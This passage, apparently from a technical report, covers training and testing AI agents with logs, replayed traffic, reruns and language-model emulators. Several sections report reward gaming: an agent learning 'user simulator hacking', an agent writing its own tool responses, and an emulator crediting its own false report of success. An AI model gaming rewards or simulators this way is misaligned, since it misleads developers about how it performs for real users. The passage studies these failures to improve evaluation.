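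They then gave the model gpt-oss-120b 93 yes-or-no questions for which Google had returned a page with the answer. They measured its forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.242 with pages that contained no later information and 0.108 with pages that gave either strong evidence about the outcome or the answer itself. They did not train the model, but a reward based on these scores would favour an agent that is good at finding leaks.

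Later information can get past a filter that relies on the date printed on a page. One page gave its last update as 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A search engine's ranking can also reveal later events, even when the pages themselves haven't changed. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search for "October 7" limited to dates before 2022. The top results are about conflict in the Middle East, although the date only became associated with it in 2023. The model's training data may also include the outcome, a leak that *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) tries to measure.

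El Lahib and colleagues recommend using frozen, dated copies of web pages for forecasting, because the agent needs to see the world as it was on a particular day. Refreshing the copies would spoil that task, but it would help the shop's agent, which needs the current rules.

### Recorded traffic that can't react

People are harder to replay than web pages because they respond to what the agent does. A recorded customer might keep asking for a refund that the agent has already issued. Developers of self-driving cars have dealt with this problem for years. Their simulators often rebuild a traffic scene from a log and let the agent drive one car, while the other cars follow their recorded paths.

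Suppose the recorded driver was travelling at 10 metres per second, with another car 15 metres behind at the same speed. If the agent slows to 5 metres per second, the gap shrinks by 5 metres every second, and the car behind, which repeats its recorded motion, hits the agent after three seconds. A real driver would have braked, but the simulator counts a collision, so training discourages the agent from slowing down even when that would be sensible. *NuPlan* (2021), which introduced a widely used driving benchmark, attributes the vast majority of interventions in such simulations to traffic that doesn't react.

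Recorded traffic can also make driving too easy. If the recorded driver merged into a gap, the same gap opens in every replay. Yadav and Meisen (2026) warn in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* that an agent can learn to wait for this guaranteed gap instead of negotiating with other drivers.

The usual alternative is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple rule that makes each car respond to the one ahead. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, give it as

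acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s* / s)²]

Here a is the car's maximum acceleration, v its speed and v₀ the driver's desired speed. The gap to the car ahead is s, and s* is the gap the driver wants to keep. The exponent δ, often 4, controls how acceleration falls as the car nears the desired speed. With δ = 4, a car at half that speed on an empty road accelerates at 94% of its maximum. If the gap is half as large as the driver wants, the last term is 4, and the car brakes about three times as hard as it can accelerate.

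IDM traffic prevents many false collisions and lets scenes run longer, according to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), a later paper on nuPlan. But training with it doesn't necessarily produce better drivers. In *Waymax* (2023), Fu, Gulino and colleagues trained and tested a simple reinforcement learning agent with both IDM and replayed traffic.

| Traffic during training | Traffic during testing | Runs with a collision |
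|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Recorded | 8.7% |
| Recorded | IDM | 4.9% |
| IDM | Recorded | 25.2% |
| IDM | IDM | 6.5% |

The agent that trained with IDM traffic crashed nearly four times as often in recorded traffic as in IDM traffic. Fu and colleagues suggest that it had little reason to learn to avoid other cars, because IDM cars stopped for it. Some of its crashes in recorded traffic were probably false collisions. But the agent that trained with recorded traffic had fewer collisions in both tests, so recorded traffic was better for training here even though it never reacted.

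### Does reactive traffic give better results?

Other results seem to favour reactive training. In *CaRL* (2025), Diffusion Planner, which learned by imitation in non-reactive traffic, scored about 90 out of 100 on nuPlan in recorded traffic and 83 in reactive IDM traffic. CaRL's own planner, which learned by reinforcement learning, scored 91.3 and 90.6. But the recorded human drive's score also fell, from 93.5 to 80.3. The human driver presumably did nothing wrong, so at least part of Diffusion Planner's drop may come from the way IDM cars behave.

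Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) with a model trained on real traffic. The new model controls the cars that interact most with the agent, while the rest follow their recorded tracks. On a random set of scenes, the human drive scored 94.3 in this traffic and 75.9 in IDM traffic. On difficult scenes, the change also reversed the ranking of two planners. The rule-based PDM-Closed fell from 75.2 to 67.3, while Diffusion Planner rose from 68.8 to 75.7.

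The human drive is a recording, so it scores best when the other cars behave much as they did in the log. A high score for it therefore doesn't prove that the modelled cars react well. In *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026), researchers tried to make traffic reactive with a model that had information on where each car was heading. The cars mostly reproduced their recorded tracks instead of responding to the agent. Training with these cars gave about the same results as training with replay, but the researchers point out that neither version was really reactive.

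Recorded traffic also favours planners that drive like the log. Distelzweig and colleagues tested planners on 1,000 scenes with a lot of interaction between cars. In IDM traffic, a planner trained by reinforcement learning scored 46.7 and one trained to imitate recorded drivers scored 27.7. In recorded traffic, the scores were 38.8 and 37.7, so a developer who tested only there would have little reason to prefer the first planner.

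Yadav and Meisen got the best balance by training with a mix of reactive and recorded cars. However, they tested only in recorded traffic to keep errors in their traffic model from affecting the scores, so their results don't show how the agent would do among drivers who respond to it. In *PerlAD* (2026), driving improved as the share of reactive scenes increased, but that share grew during training, so some of the improvement may come from more practice.

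Some developers still prefer recorded traffic. *DriveMLP* (2026) uses it because its reward compares the agent's path with the recorded driver's at every step. If the other cars reacted to the agent, the recorded path might no longer be good to follow. Using recorded traffic keeps the reward consistent but ties the agent to what one driver did.

In *DriveZero* (2026), most other vehicles follow an approximation of IDM, while pedestrians stay on their recorded tracks. Because neither responds as real people do, the simulator can also let the agent's own policy control some of the other cars, which is called self-play. Those cars react, but the agent may learn to drive well only among cars like itself. In Distelzweig and colleagues' tests, a planner trained by self-play scored 59.5 among cars with the same kind of policy and 44.3 among more cautious drivers.

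## What if the same action would not bring the same result twice?

Random differences can keep a run from matching a recorded path, even when the agent attempts the same task. When the path does match, the replay returns the one recorded outcome every time, so a lucky result looks certain. A developer who can restore the starting state and try an action many times can learn how often it works. But no one can tell from a log what would have happened in a particular run if the action had been different and everything else the same.

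### Where randomness enters

Two runs of the shop's agent on the same ticket can differ for several reasons:

- The environment may be random. Customers with the same broken lamp give different answers to the same question, and a tool may fail in one call out of twenty.
- Timing can change what the agent sees. A page may not have finished loading when the agent clicks. In the test environment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp used, the standard program runs several tasks at once from a single stream of random numbers, so the order in which the tasks happen to run affects which calls fail.
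- Outside services slow down, return errors or change their content. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) adds that timeouts and rules for retrying failed calls also make runs differ.
- The model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token.

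Even at temperature zero, the same prompt can produce different text. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces this to rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 is 1,000 if you add from left to right, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000. If you add the two fours first, the total is 1,010. Fast model software chooses the order partly by how many requests it is processing together. When two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

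*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that results at temperature zero also varied with the type and number of graphics processors. The variation almost disappeared when the model calculated with 32-bit numbers instead of less precise 16-bit ones. Users of a hosted model usually can't control the hardware or the precision. In a very small test by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, a hosted model given the same prompt and random seed gave a different answer in each of four comparisons, while a model they served themselves reproduced its output exactly in all 34 calls.

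One different token can change the rest of a run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents by repeating each of 500 tasks ten times in 12 configurations. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then used different strategies. In one configuration at temperature zero, the share of tasks solved varied between 19.8% and 25.2%.

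### Why an identical task misses its recorded path

In *PreAct*, Li (2026) tested Muscle-Mem, a tool that records the actions an agent used to complete a task and repeats them the next time without consulting the model. The website is live, so a cache miss means that the recorded actions no longer fit the page. Li used 12 tasks from the WebArena benchmark, all on the administration pages of an online shop. The tasks were identical the second time, yet Muscle-Mem had cache misses on 50 to 67% of them, depending on the repetition.

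A recorded click refers to a particular element, such as a button with a certain label. If the page has changed and that element is missing, the replay waits for it and times out after about 30 seconds. Longer paths are more likely to fail. If each step has a 95% chance of matching, all the steps in a 15-step path match only 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵).

The miss rate in Li's experiment may reflect lasting changes to the site as well as random differences, because the experiment doesn't separate the two. The misses did little damage because Muscle-Mem handed those tasks back to the full agent. On average, Muscle-Mem completed 7.0 of the 12 tasks the first time and 6.25 the second.

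Re-running recorded code can also give different results. Liu and Lu re-ran the unchanged code from 71 failed AppWorld runs. With the original settings, as far as they could reconstruct them, 42 runs matched the record in printed output, database changes and test results. When they reset the random-number generator before every step, 68 matched.

Most of the original mismatches were minor. In 25 of the 29 cases, the first difference was in text about when a login token expired. Liu and Lu let the code continue past that point, and 24 of these runs reached the recorded database state and test result. A strict comparison therefore rejects many replays that are good enough for fixed code. A live agent, however, might react to the changed text. Rules that ignore timestamps and tokens, such as those in Weblica by Kar and colleagues, are safe only if those details don't matter to the task.

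A replay can also pass all three checks but differ from the original run. In the AppWorld run with 20 logins, the replay without resets passed even though it produced 20 different tokens and the record contains only one. The replay with resets reproduced that token.

### Running part of a record live

Chronicle, the testing tool by Chawla and Koul, lets a developer keep part of a recorded run fixed and run the rest with new code. They call this cut-point replay. The developer marks the boundaries where a run could vary: calls to the model, calls to tools, and decisions about which step comes next. Chronicle saves the input and output each time the run crosses one.

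In one test case, an agent mistakes an order number for an amount of money, so for order 10417 it requests a refund of $10,417. The developer adds a cap on refunds and wants to check that the cap would have stopped this refund.

| Boundary | Where the response comes from |
|---|---|
| First model call, which requests the refund | The record |
| Refund tool | The new code, running live |
| Second model call, which reads the tool's result | The model, running live |

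The recorded request ensures the test repeats the original mistake. The last call has to run live because the record contains no reply to a blocked refund. If every response came from the record, the refund would appear to go through whether or not the cap worked.

Chronicle looks up stored responses by boundary name and position, so the third call to a tool gets that tool's third recorded response. If the new code makes an extra call at a recorded boundary, or skips one, the replay raises an error instead of returning a made-up response, so the developer knows to make a new recording. In training, the same rule would end the run at an unexpected call, much like the match-or-stop methods for phone agents.

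The check counts calls under each name, so it doesn't detect a change in the order of calls to different tools. If the developer forgets to mark a call, it runs live without any warning. A stored response may also be wrong if it depended on something outside its recorded input, such as the time or the contents of a database.

Chawla and Koul tried Chronicle on six incidents. In all six, its tests failed the faulty code and passed both the corrected code and harmless edits. They then made 192 small changes to the corrected tools, such as replacing ">" with "≥", and the tests caught 51 of them. None of the 141 missed changes let the recorded unsafe action through, but 110 of them could not be caught with these recordings because each recording tests only one input. The incidents had three steps each and used simulated models that always gave the same answers, so it is unclear how well the method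 works when the live part varies.

### When the log contains only successes

Suppose the shop can offer a voucher, which settles 30% of complaints, or a refund, which settles 80%. Operators try each one 100 times, and the shop keeps only the successful runs. The log then contains 30 vouchers and 80 refunds. In replay, both actions succeed every time, so reinforcement learning gives the agent no reason to prefer refunds.

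Imitating the log works somewhat better because refunds make up 73% of the successful runs. An agent that copied this mix would settle about 66% of complaints, which is more than the operators' 55% but well below the 80% it would settle by always issuing refunds.

The mix also depends on what the operators tried. With 800 vouchers and 100 refunds, the successful runs would include 240 vouchers and 80 refunds. The agent would then offer vouchers 75% of the time and settle 42.5% of complaints, compared with the operators' 35.6%.

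This agrees with *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026), which finds that imitating successes improves cautiously on the logging policy if the developer's definition of success matches the real goal. If it doesn't, imitation can do badly. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example in which one action always yields a reward of 1, while a gamble sometimes yields 1 but averages −2.5. An agent that imitates only the runs with a reward of 1 will gamble a third of the time and average −0.17. More data won't help, because the filter removes every losing gamble.

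One remedy, ESPER, groups runs by what the agent did and tries to keep luck out of the grouping. It then labels each run with its group's average result, so a gamble gets the same label whether it wins or loses. In the puzzle game 2048, ESPER scored 0.81 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.57 for an agent trained on individual results and 0.70 for the pessimistic method CQL. ESPER needs the failures to calculate these averages, so it can't correct for luck in a log that contains only successes.

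Selecting successful runs can make an agent look much more reliable than it is. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the coding agent DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. A log that kept only the successes from those five attempts would cover more than half the tasks, and a reader couldn't tell from it that many of the solutions depended on luck.

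### The best of ten equal attempts

Even if the developer keeps the failures, picking the run with the highest score still favors lucky runs. If ten attempts are equally good and their scores differ only because of normally distributed noise, the best score will be about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average. The excess is about 0.6 standard deviations with two attempts and about 2.5 with 100.

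In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' configurations, Qwen3-32B solved an average of 22.3% of tasks over ten complete evaluations, with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. Its best evaluation was 25.2%, 1.6 standard deviations above the average. A developer who saw only that result might prefer this agent to one that solves 24% on average.

Replaying the winning record can't reveal that its score was lucky, because the replay produces the same score every time. For instance, in Dream-RSI's replays, an attempt with a lucky score keeps that score whenever a search program reaches it. Repeated live runs of the attempt would probably give a lower average score. Averaging four independent runs of each candidate before choosing one would halve both the noise and the expected exaggeration.

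The candidates usually differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead is real. If true quality and noise are both normally distributed and have equal variance, about half of the winner's lead over the average is real.

### Changing the action but not the luck

One way to take luck out of a comparison is to change the action while keeping every chance event the same. Structural causal models, which Oberst and Sontag use for this purpose, write the next state as

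next state = f(current state, action, U)

where U stands for everything left to chance. Once U is known, the result is certain. To ask what another action would have done, the developer works out which values of U are consistent with the logged result, changes the action, and calculates the next state again with the same values.

Oberst and Sontag propose a particular form for f. Each possible outcome i has a probability pᵢ under the chosen action and gets a random number gᵢ from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve. The outcome with the highest total wins:

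outcome = the i with the largest log(pᵢ) + gᵢ

Suppose the random numbers are 0.5 for a settled complaint and 0.2 for an unsettled one. For a refund, the totals are log(0.8) + 0.5 = 0.28 and log(0.2) + 0.2 = −1.41, so the refund settles the complaint. For a voucher, they are log(0.3) + 0.5 = −0.70 and log(0.7) + 0.2 = −0.16, so the voucher fails. The log doesn't contain the random numbers, so the method draws many sets that fit the logged result and calculates how often each alternative outcome occurs.

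The weakness is that f is a choice. Here are three ways customers might behave, all of which produce the same success rates:

| How customers respond | Refund works | Voucher works | If a refund worked, chance that a voucher would have worked too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who would accept a voucher would also accept a refund | 80% | 30% | 37.5% |
| The two responses are unrelated | 80% | 30% | 30% |
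| Everyone who would reject a refund would accept a voucher | 80% | 30% | 12.5% |

In the last row, the 20% who reject refunds all accept vouchers. That leaves only 10% of customers who would accept either offer, which is 10 / 80 = 12.5% of those who accept refunds. Each customer receives only one offer, so no log can show which row is true. The Gumbel model gives 37.5% because, with two possible outcomes, Oberst and Sontag's rule amounts to assuming the first row.

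A more cautious developer could report the whole range, from 12.5% to 37.5%, but such ranges are often too wide to be useful. If each offer worked half the time, the range would run from 0 to 100%. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* notes that ranges tend to be this wide without extra assumptions, and that the uncertainty compounds over several steps.

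Keeping luck fixed also can't correct a faulty model of the environment. Oberst and Sontag tested a treatment policy for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, using 1,000 simulated patients. They hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status. Their method and importance weighting both rated the new policy above the original, but the new policy did worse in the simulator. The individual comparisons were still useful. In one case, the new policy stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, and the model predicted a quick recovery. A doctor checking the patient's full records could have spotted the error.

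### Sampling again from the same state

A developer who can restore a state and run it live can measure how often each action works without assuming a model of the randomness. With a hundred tries of each action, the standard error of each success rate would be four or five percentage points, which is easily small enough to tell 30% from 80%. Reliably telling 75% from 80% would take about 1,100 tries of each action.

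Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, use this idea to train coding agents. At up to four points in a run, their system restores the software project, samples a different action and lets the agent continue to the end. It then scores the original action by

advantage = result of the original run − result of the alternative run

where each result is 1 for success and 0 for failure. On SWE-bench Verified, the trained agent solved 41.7% of tasks, compared with 36.7% for ordinary GRPO given the same amount of training time on the same hardware.

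Comparing one run of each action is a noisy test. If the original action works 80% of the time and the alternative 30%, the original does better in 56% of pairs (0.8 × 0.7), the alternative does better in 6% (0.2 × 0.3), and the remaining 38% are ties. The average difference is still 0.56 − 0.06 = 0.5, which matches the true gap in success rates, so the noise tends to cancel over many pairs.

The researchers reduced this noise by keeping only tasks that passed a consistency check over three reruns, but such a check can miss some randomness. If all three results must agree, a task that comes out differently in 5% of runs still has about an 86% chance of passing.

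Using the same chance events in both runs could reduce the noise further, but Shah notes that this is hard once the agent's context differs between runs. Suppose a photo request adds a tool call to one run. The random number that made the third call fail in one run may then apply to a different call in the other, so matching calls would no longer get the same chance events.

Repeated sampling recovers the success rates in the table above, but it can't show which row is true, because each try shows the result of only one action. The sampling also depends on an accurate copy of the state. If the copy is missing a list of cancelled login tokens, for example, every sample contains the same error, and averaging can't remove it.

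Comparing restored copies only with one another may not reveal that they differ from the original run. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored five copies with the same random seed, the copies matched each other at all 24 points, including those where they differed from the original. The task's final result never changed either, because the test policy retried failed calls until they worked. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend comparing restored copies with the original run, and deciding beforehand whether the copies must repeat it exactly or only match how often each outcome occurs.

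## Can a language model supply the missing responses?

A language model can write a response to any action missing from the log, so a run never has to end for lack of a recorded response. These responses are guesses, and they are accurate when a tool only looks something up but poor when an action changes several things at once. Customers simulated by language models are also easier to deal with than real ones. Agents trained on emulated responses have still improved on outside benchmarks, although those benchmarks also used simulated customers.

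### How emulation works

Suppose the shop's agent asks for a photo of the broken lamp, and the log contains no reply. Emulation fills the gap in four steps:

1. The training system writes a prompt that describes the customer or tool and includes the run so far and the agent's new action. It may add similar exchanges from the log.
2. A language model, the emulator, writes a response that fits.
3. The system adds this response to the agent's history as if it were real.
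4. The agent chooses its next action, and the process repeats.

Real and emulated responses depend on different things:

real response ~ P(response | state, action)
emulated response ~ p(response | description, history, action)

The symbol ~ means "drawn from". The state includes facts such as whether the customer really has a broken lamp. The emulator has only the text in its prompt and must guess whatever the text doesn't specify. Later responses build on those guesses.

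*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* gives an example in which an agent requested a customer's profile, but the emulator's reference trajectory contained no such request. The emulator reasoned that it could fill the missing fields with plausible data, and returned a profile with a street address and a date of birth.

### Emulating only the cache misses

*GroupTravelBench*, which tests agents that plan trips for groups, uses emulation only when its cache has no answer. The cache holds about 250,000 real responses from ten tools for finding places, routes, trains, flights and so on.

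When a call isn't in the cache, a language model writes a response based on the tool's description and the eight most similar cached calls. The system saves this response in a separate file so that it can't be mistaken for a real one. Developers can use that file to make the real calls later and add the results to the cache.

The researchers also ran four agents with live services answering the cache misses. The scores in the table average four measures, including how many of the travellers' preferences the agent discovered and whether the plan was feasible.

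| Agent | Calls found in the cache | Score with emulated responses | Score with live responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37.7% | 41.3 | 40.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.8% | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 62.6% | 26.9 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 61.7% | 36.8 | 37.3 |

The scores barely differ, even for GPT-5.1, which got emulated responses to more than 60% of its calls. This is good evidence that emulation can stand in for search tools in an evaluation. But the scores are for finished plans, so they don't measure how many individual responses were right. No agent produced a feasible plan more than 12% of the time, so an invented train time may often have made no difference to the score. Also, the tools only look things up, so the emulator never had to keep track of a booking or a payment.

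### Training entirely on emulated responses

Simia, the system in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, replaces the environment completely. In the first stage, GPT-5 and o4-mini write whole trajectories, including the user's requests, the agent's actions and the tools' responses, and a smaller model learns to imitate them. In the second stage, the smaller model chooses its own actions, and o4-mini writes the response to each one. At the end, o4-mini gives a reward of 1 if it judges that the agent succeeded and 0 if not.

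The researchers tried this on OfficeBench, a set of office tasks involving programs such as Word, Excel and a calendar. The agent was based on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it on tasks that use one program and tested it on tasks that use two or three.

| Training | Two-program tasks completed | Three-program tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of simulated runs | 57.8% | 27.3% |
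| Imitation, then reinforcement learning in the real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with emulated responses | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Surprisingly, agents did better with the emulator than with the real environment, which the researchers attribute to more helpful feedback. In one case, the real software returned only a fixed error message, while the emulator's message gave the reason, a meeting that overlapped with a lunch break, and the agent corrected its plan. That explanation was technically an error, because the real software would never have given it, but it still helped, probably because it identified the mistake to avoid.

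The emulator's prompt for OfficeBench included the data for the task, which logs may not provide, so the emulator had less to guess. On τ²-Bench, a test for customer-service agents, it had only the rules and a reference conversation. Reinforcement learning added little there, improving an agent based on Qwen3-8B from 49.3% to 51.0% and one based on Qwen2.5-7B from 40.1% to 42.8%. Most of the improvement had come earlier, from imitation, which raised the Qwen3-8B agent from 23.8% to 49.3%. Imitating 5,000 simulated runs produced a better agent on this benchmark than imitating 5,000 runs from a real environment, but the researchers didn't make that comparison for reinforcement learning.

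### Keeping track of changes

Some actions have effects that don't show up until later. If an agent deletes a file, the terminal often prints nothing. If the agent then tries to read the file, the terminal should return an error. An emulator that works only from the history has to infer that the file is gone, but it may instead repeat the file's contents from earlier in the text.

Trace2Env, the system in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, keeps an explicit record of such changes. It combines three sources of information:

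- The worldbook is a reference book that a model builds once from the logs. It contains the formats of actions, recorded exchanges and general rules, with links to the evidence for each rule.
- The episode state lists what is currently true in this run, such as that report.txt no longer exists.
- The memory holds the earlier exchanges in this run.

When the agent acts, the emulator looks up relevant entries in the worldbook. A file that appears in an old log may not exist in the new run, so the system labels each entry as supporting evidence, as uncertain, or as a guide to format only.

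The emulator then proposes a response and a list of changes to the episode state. For the deletion, the response is blank and the change is the removal of report.txt. A separate program tries the changes on a copy of the state, checks them against the worldbook's rules and accepts or rejects them. Accepted changes last for the rest of the run, so a later attempt to read the file returns the missing-file error.

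In the shop, this design could stop a second refund on the same order if the logs reveal the rule against it. It would help less with the photo request. The worldbook can show how customers write, but if no operator ever asked for a photo, it contains no evidence of how many customers would send one.

### Does it look right, and does it work?

There are two ways to test an emulator. One is to compare its next response with the real one. The other is to let an agent complete a task in the simulation, then repeat its actions in the real environment and check whether they work.

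The first test covered seven environments, including terminals, phone apps and websites. A language model scored each response from 0 to 100 for accuracy, consistency, realism and similar qualities. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the emulator, Trace2Env averaged 75.9, compared with 69.5 for a plain prompt containing the environment's description and the history. Adding five similar exchanges from the logs to the plain prompt raised its average to 73.8, so these examples gave about two-thirds of the improvement without any worldbook or state tracking.

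The second test used two text games. ALFWorld is set in a household and SciWorld in a science laboratory.

| Game and emulator | Success when acting in the real game | Success in the simulation | Success when the simulated run's actions were repeated in the real game |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, plain prompt | 93% | 97% | 3% |
| ALFWorld, Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% |
| SciWorld, plain prompt | 85% | 92.5% | 45% |
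| SciWorld, Trace2Env | 85% | 87.5% | 60% |

A developer who looked only at success in the simulation would choose the plain prompt, although almost none of its ALFWorld runs worked in the real game. One run shows how this can happen. The agent tried to put down a box of tissues with a "put" command that the game doesn't support. The plain emulator reported success, and the rest of the run was consistent with that false report. Trace2Env correctly left the box in the agent's hands. The agent then asked for help, found the right command, "move", and finished the task. Most ALFWorld tasks involve placing an object somewhere, so this mistake could account for many of the failures.

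Repeating a fixed list of actions is a harsh test, because an agent in the real game would notice that "put" had failed and could try something else. The 3% therefore doesn't estimate how well an agent would do after training with the plain emulator. The researchers didn't train any agents with either emulator, so we don't yet know how much Trace2Env's better score would help in training.

### Invented facts and forgotten changes

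Many invented facts are harmless. If an emulator gives a lamp a price of $40 instead of $45, the agent can still learn to look up the price before issuing a refund. An invented rule does more damage. If the emulator approves a $400 refund that the real shop would send to a manager, the agent learns to issue such refunds without the manager's approval.

State changes that a model omits are harder to notice. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 400 tool calls from 167 software environments. Each model received the complete current state, the agent's call and the tool's code. It had to write the tool's reply and list every change to the state, and the researchers compared its answers with the results of running the code.

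| Changes the call should make | State exactly right afterwards (range across the seven models) |
|---|---|
| None | 99–100% |
| 1–2 | 22–50% |
| 3–6 | 8.5–17.5% |
| 7–12 | 4–28% |

The models often missed side effects, and many predicted no change for larger updates. Some did better on the largest updates than on medium ones because many of the largest repeat one simple change several times.

In four of the models, the reply was still exactly right in 50 to 64% of the cases where an update with at least three changes went wrong. In the shop example, the agent would read that the refund had gone through while the emulator's record still showed the order as unrefunded. A reward based on that record would count a correct refund as a failure, and basing the reward on the conversation instead would leave the error undetected.

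These figures overstate how often the models made errors that matter. A single wrong detail counted as a complete failure, and some details, such as the time on the computer's clock, were impossible to predict. The main results also come from models working without extended reasoning, and stronger models have come out since. But the test was easier than emulating from logs in other ways, because the models had the tool's code and a correct starting state for every call. An emulator that relies on its own earlier output would carry its mistakes into later responses.

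Training a model for the task helped a little. The 4-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues trained got the state right in 45.3% of all 400 cases, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven larger models. It still failed almost every time a call made five or more changes.

### Simulated customers are too easy

A recorded customer can't answer a new question, so developers often have a language model play the customer. Two studies from 2026 compared these simulated customers with people playing the same role. Both used τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, and gave the people and the models the same written instructions.

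Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people for 165 tasks and compared them with customers simulated by 31 models. The simulated customers were more cooperative than the people and more like one another. They tended to give all their information at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they tried something else instead of objecting. As a result, agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people.

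The researchers combined measures of behaviour, task results and customer ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or write like people scored lower, between 46.9 and 67.2.

Simulated customers aren't always easier for an agent than real people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 retail tasks of varying difficulty, measured by how often the agent had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with only 39.0% of participants in the United States, but on tasks where it had always failed, it succeeded with 30.8% of them. The improvement on the tasks it had always failed may be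 partly luck, since a task with a true success rate of 20% has about a one in three chance of producing five failures in a row. Luck is a less likely explanation for the drop on the 60% tasks.

The mismatch was larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. Across difficulty levels, the average difference from the simulated results was 20.3 percentage points for the first group and 11.7 for the second. The agent also succeeded less often with the first group (39.4%, compared with 50.6%). An agent trained only with simulated customers may therefore be least prepared for the groups with which it already succeeds least often.

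An agent's measured success also depends on which model plays the customer. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer could mistake a difference of that size for a real improvement in the agent.

The participants in both studies were role-playing. People with their own money at stake may be less patient, so the true gap could be larger.

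### Learning to suit the simulator

Reinforcement learning can make these errors worse because it favours whatever earns a reward, including behaviour that works only on the emulator. *LOGIGEN* (2026) tested this with a 32-billion-parameter customer-service agent. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer, which was the only simulated part; the tools were real software, and the reward depended on the final contents of a database.

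The researchers trained one agent with the customer model's temperature set to 0.1, which made the customer's replies very predictable, and another with it set to 1.0, which made them more varied. The agent trained with the predictable customer earned higher rewards and improved faster. It also continued to do well in tests where the same model played the customer.

The results changed when GPT-4.1 played the customer. On retail tasks, the agent trained with the predictable customer reached its highest score after about 600 to 700 training steps. Its score then fell sharply, even though its training reward stayed high. The score of the agent trained with the more varied customer held steady or improved, and eventually became the higher of the two.

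*LOGIGEN* calls this "user simulator hacking" and suggests that the agent learned phrasings that drew extra hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek-V3.2. The agent's lower scores with an unfamiliar customer fit that explanation, but they would also fit an agent that had become too used to one style of writing. Its performance with people is unknown, because GPT-4.1 is a simulated customer too.

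This agent couldn't earn a reward by persuading the customer that a refund had gone through, because the database had to show the refund. Simia lacks that protection because the same model writes the responses and judges success. If the model wrongly reports that a refund worked, it may well use its own report as evidence when it sets the reward.

### What an emulator's reward is evidence of

Suppose an immediate refund ends well in 70% of cases, both in the emulator and in the real shop. If the agent asks for a photo first, 60% of real customers send one and their cases end well, while the rest give up. In the emulator, 95% of customers send one, and their cases also end well. Training will then teach the agent to ask for a photo, although asking lowers the share of real cases that end well from 70% to 60%.

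More practice doesn't correct this. With 1,000 simulated photo requests, the standard error of the success rate is about 0.7 percentage points, but the estimate settles around 95%, not 60%. The reward is evidence of how the emulator responds to photo requests. It is evidence about customers only if the developer has some other reason to believe that they respond as the emulator does.

Running several emulators helps expose errors they don't share, as the GPT-4.1 test did. But most of the models Zhou and colleagues tested were too cooperative, so agreement between emulators could just reflect a common bias.

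### Can a rough emulator still teach?

Chen and colleagues designed DreamGym on the principle that responses don't have to be perfectly realistic to be useful. A good argument for this is that training depends on which actions do better than others, so an emulator that makes every action look 15 percentage points too successful still ranks them correctly. Many useful habits also don't depend on exact details. For example, an agent can use a thousand invented orders to learn to check an order before refunding it.

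*EnvACE* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests an extreme version of this idea, in which the agent writes the environment's responses itself. It makes a tool call, writes what the tool might return, and continues from there. The reward depends on whether a program or another language model judges the task successful. Training reinforces both the actions and the invented responses in successful runs, so the agent could in principle learn to write responses that make its tasks easier.

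The table compares the resulting agent with the untrained model, Qwen3-8B. It also includes Simulator-8B, which appears to be a Simia model.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | EnvACE | Simulator-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL-v4 (calling software functions) | 44.0 | 46.0 | 19.8 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 30.0 | 36.7 | 38.5 |
| VitaBench (deliveries, shops and travel) | 11.4 | 16.0 | 1.8 |

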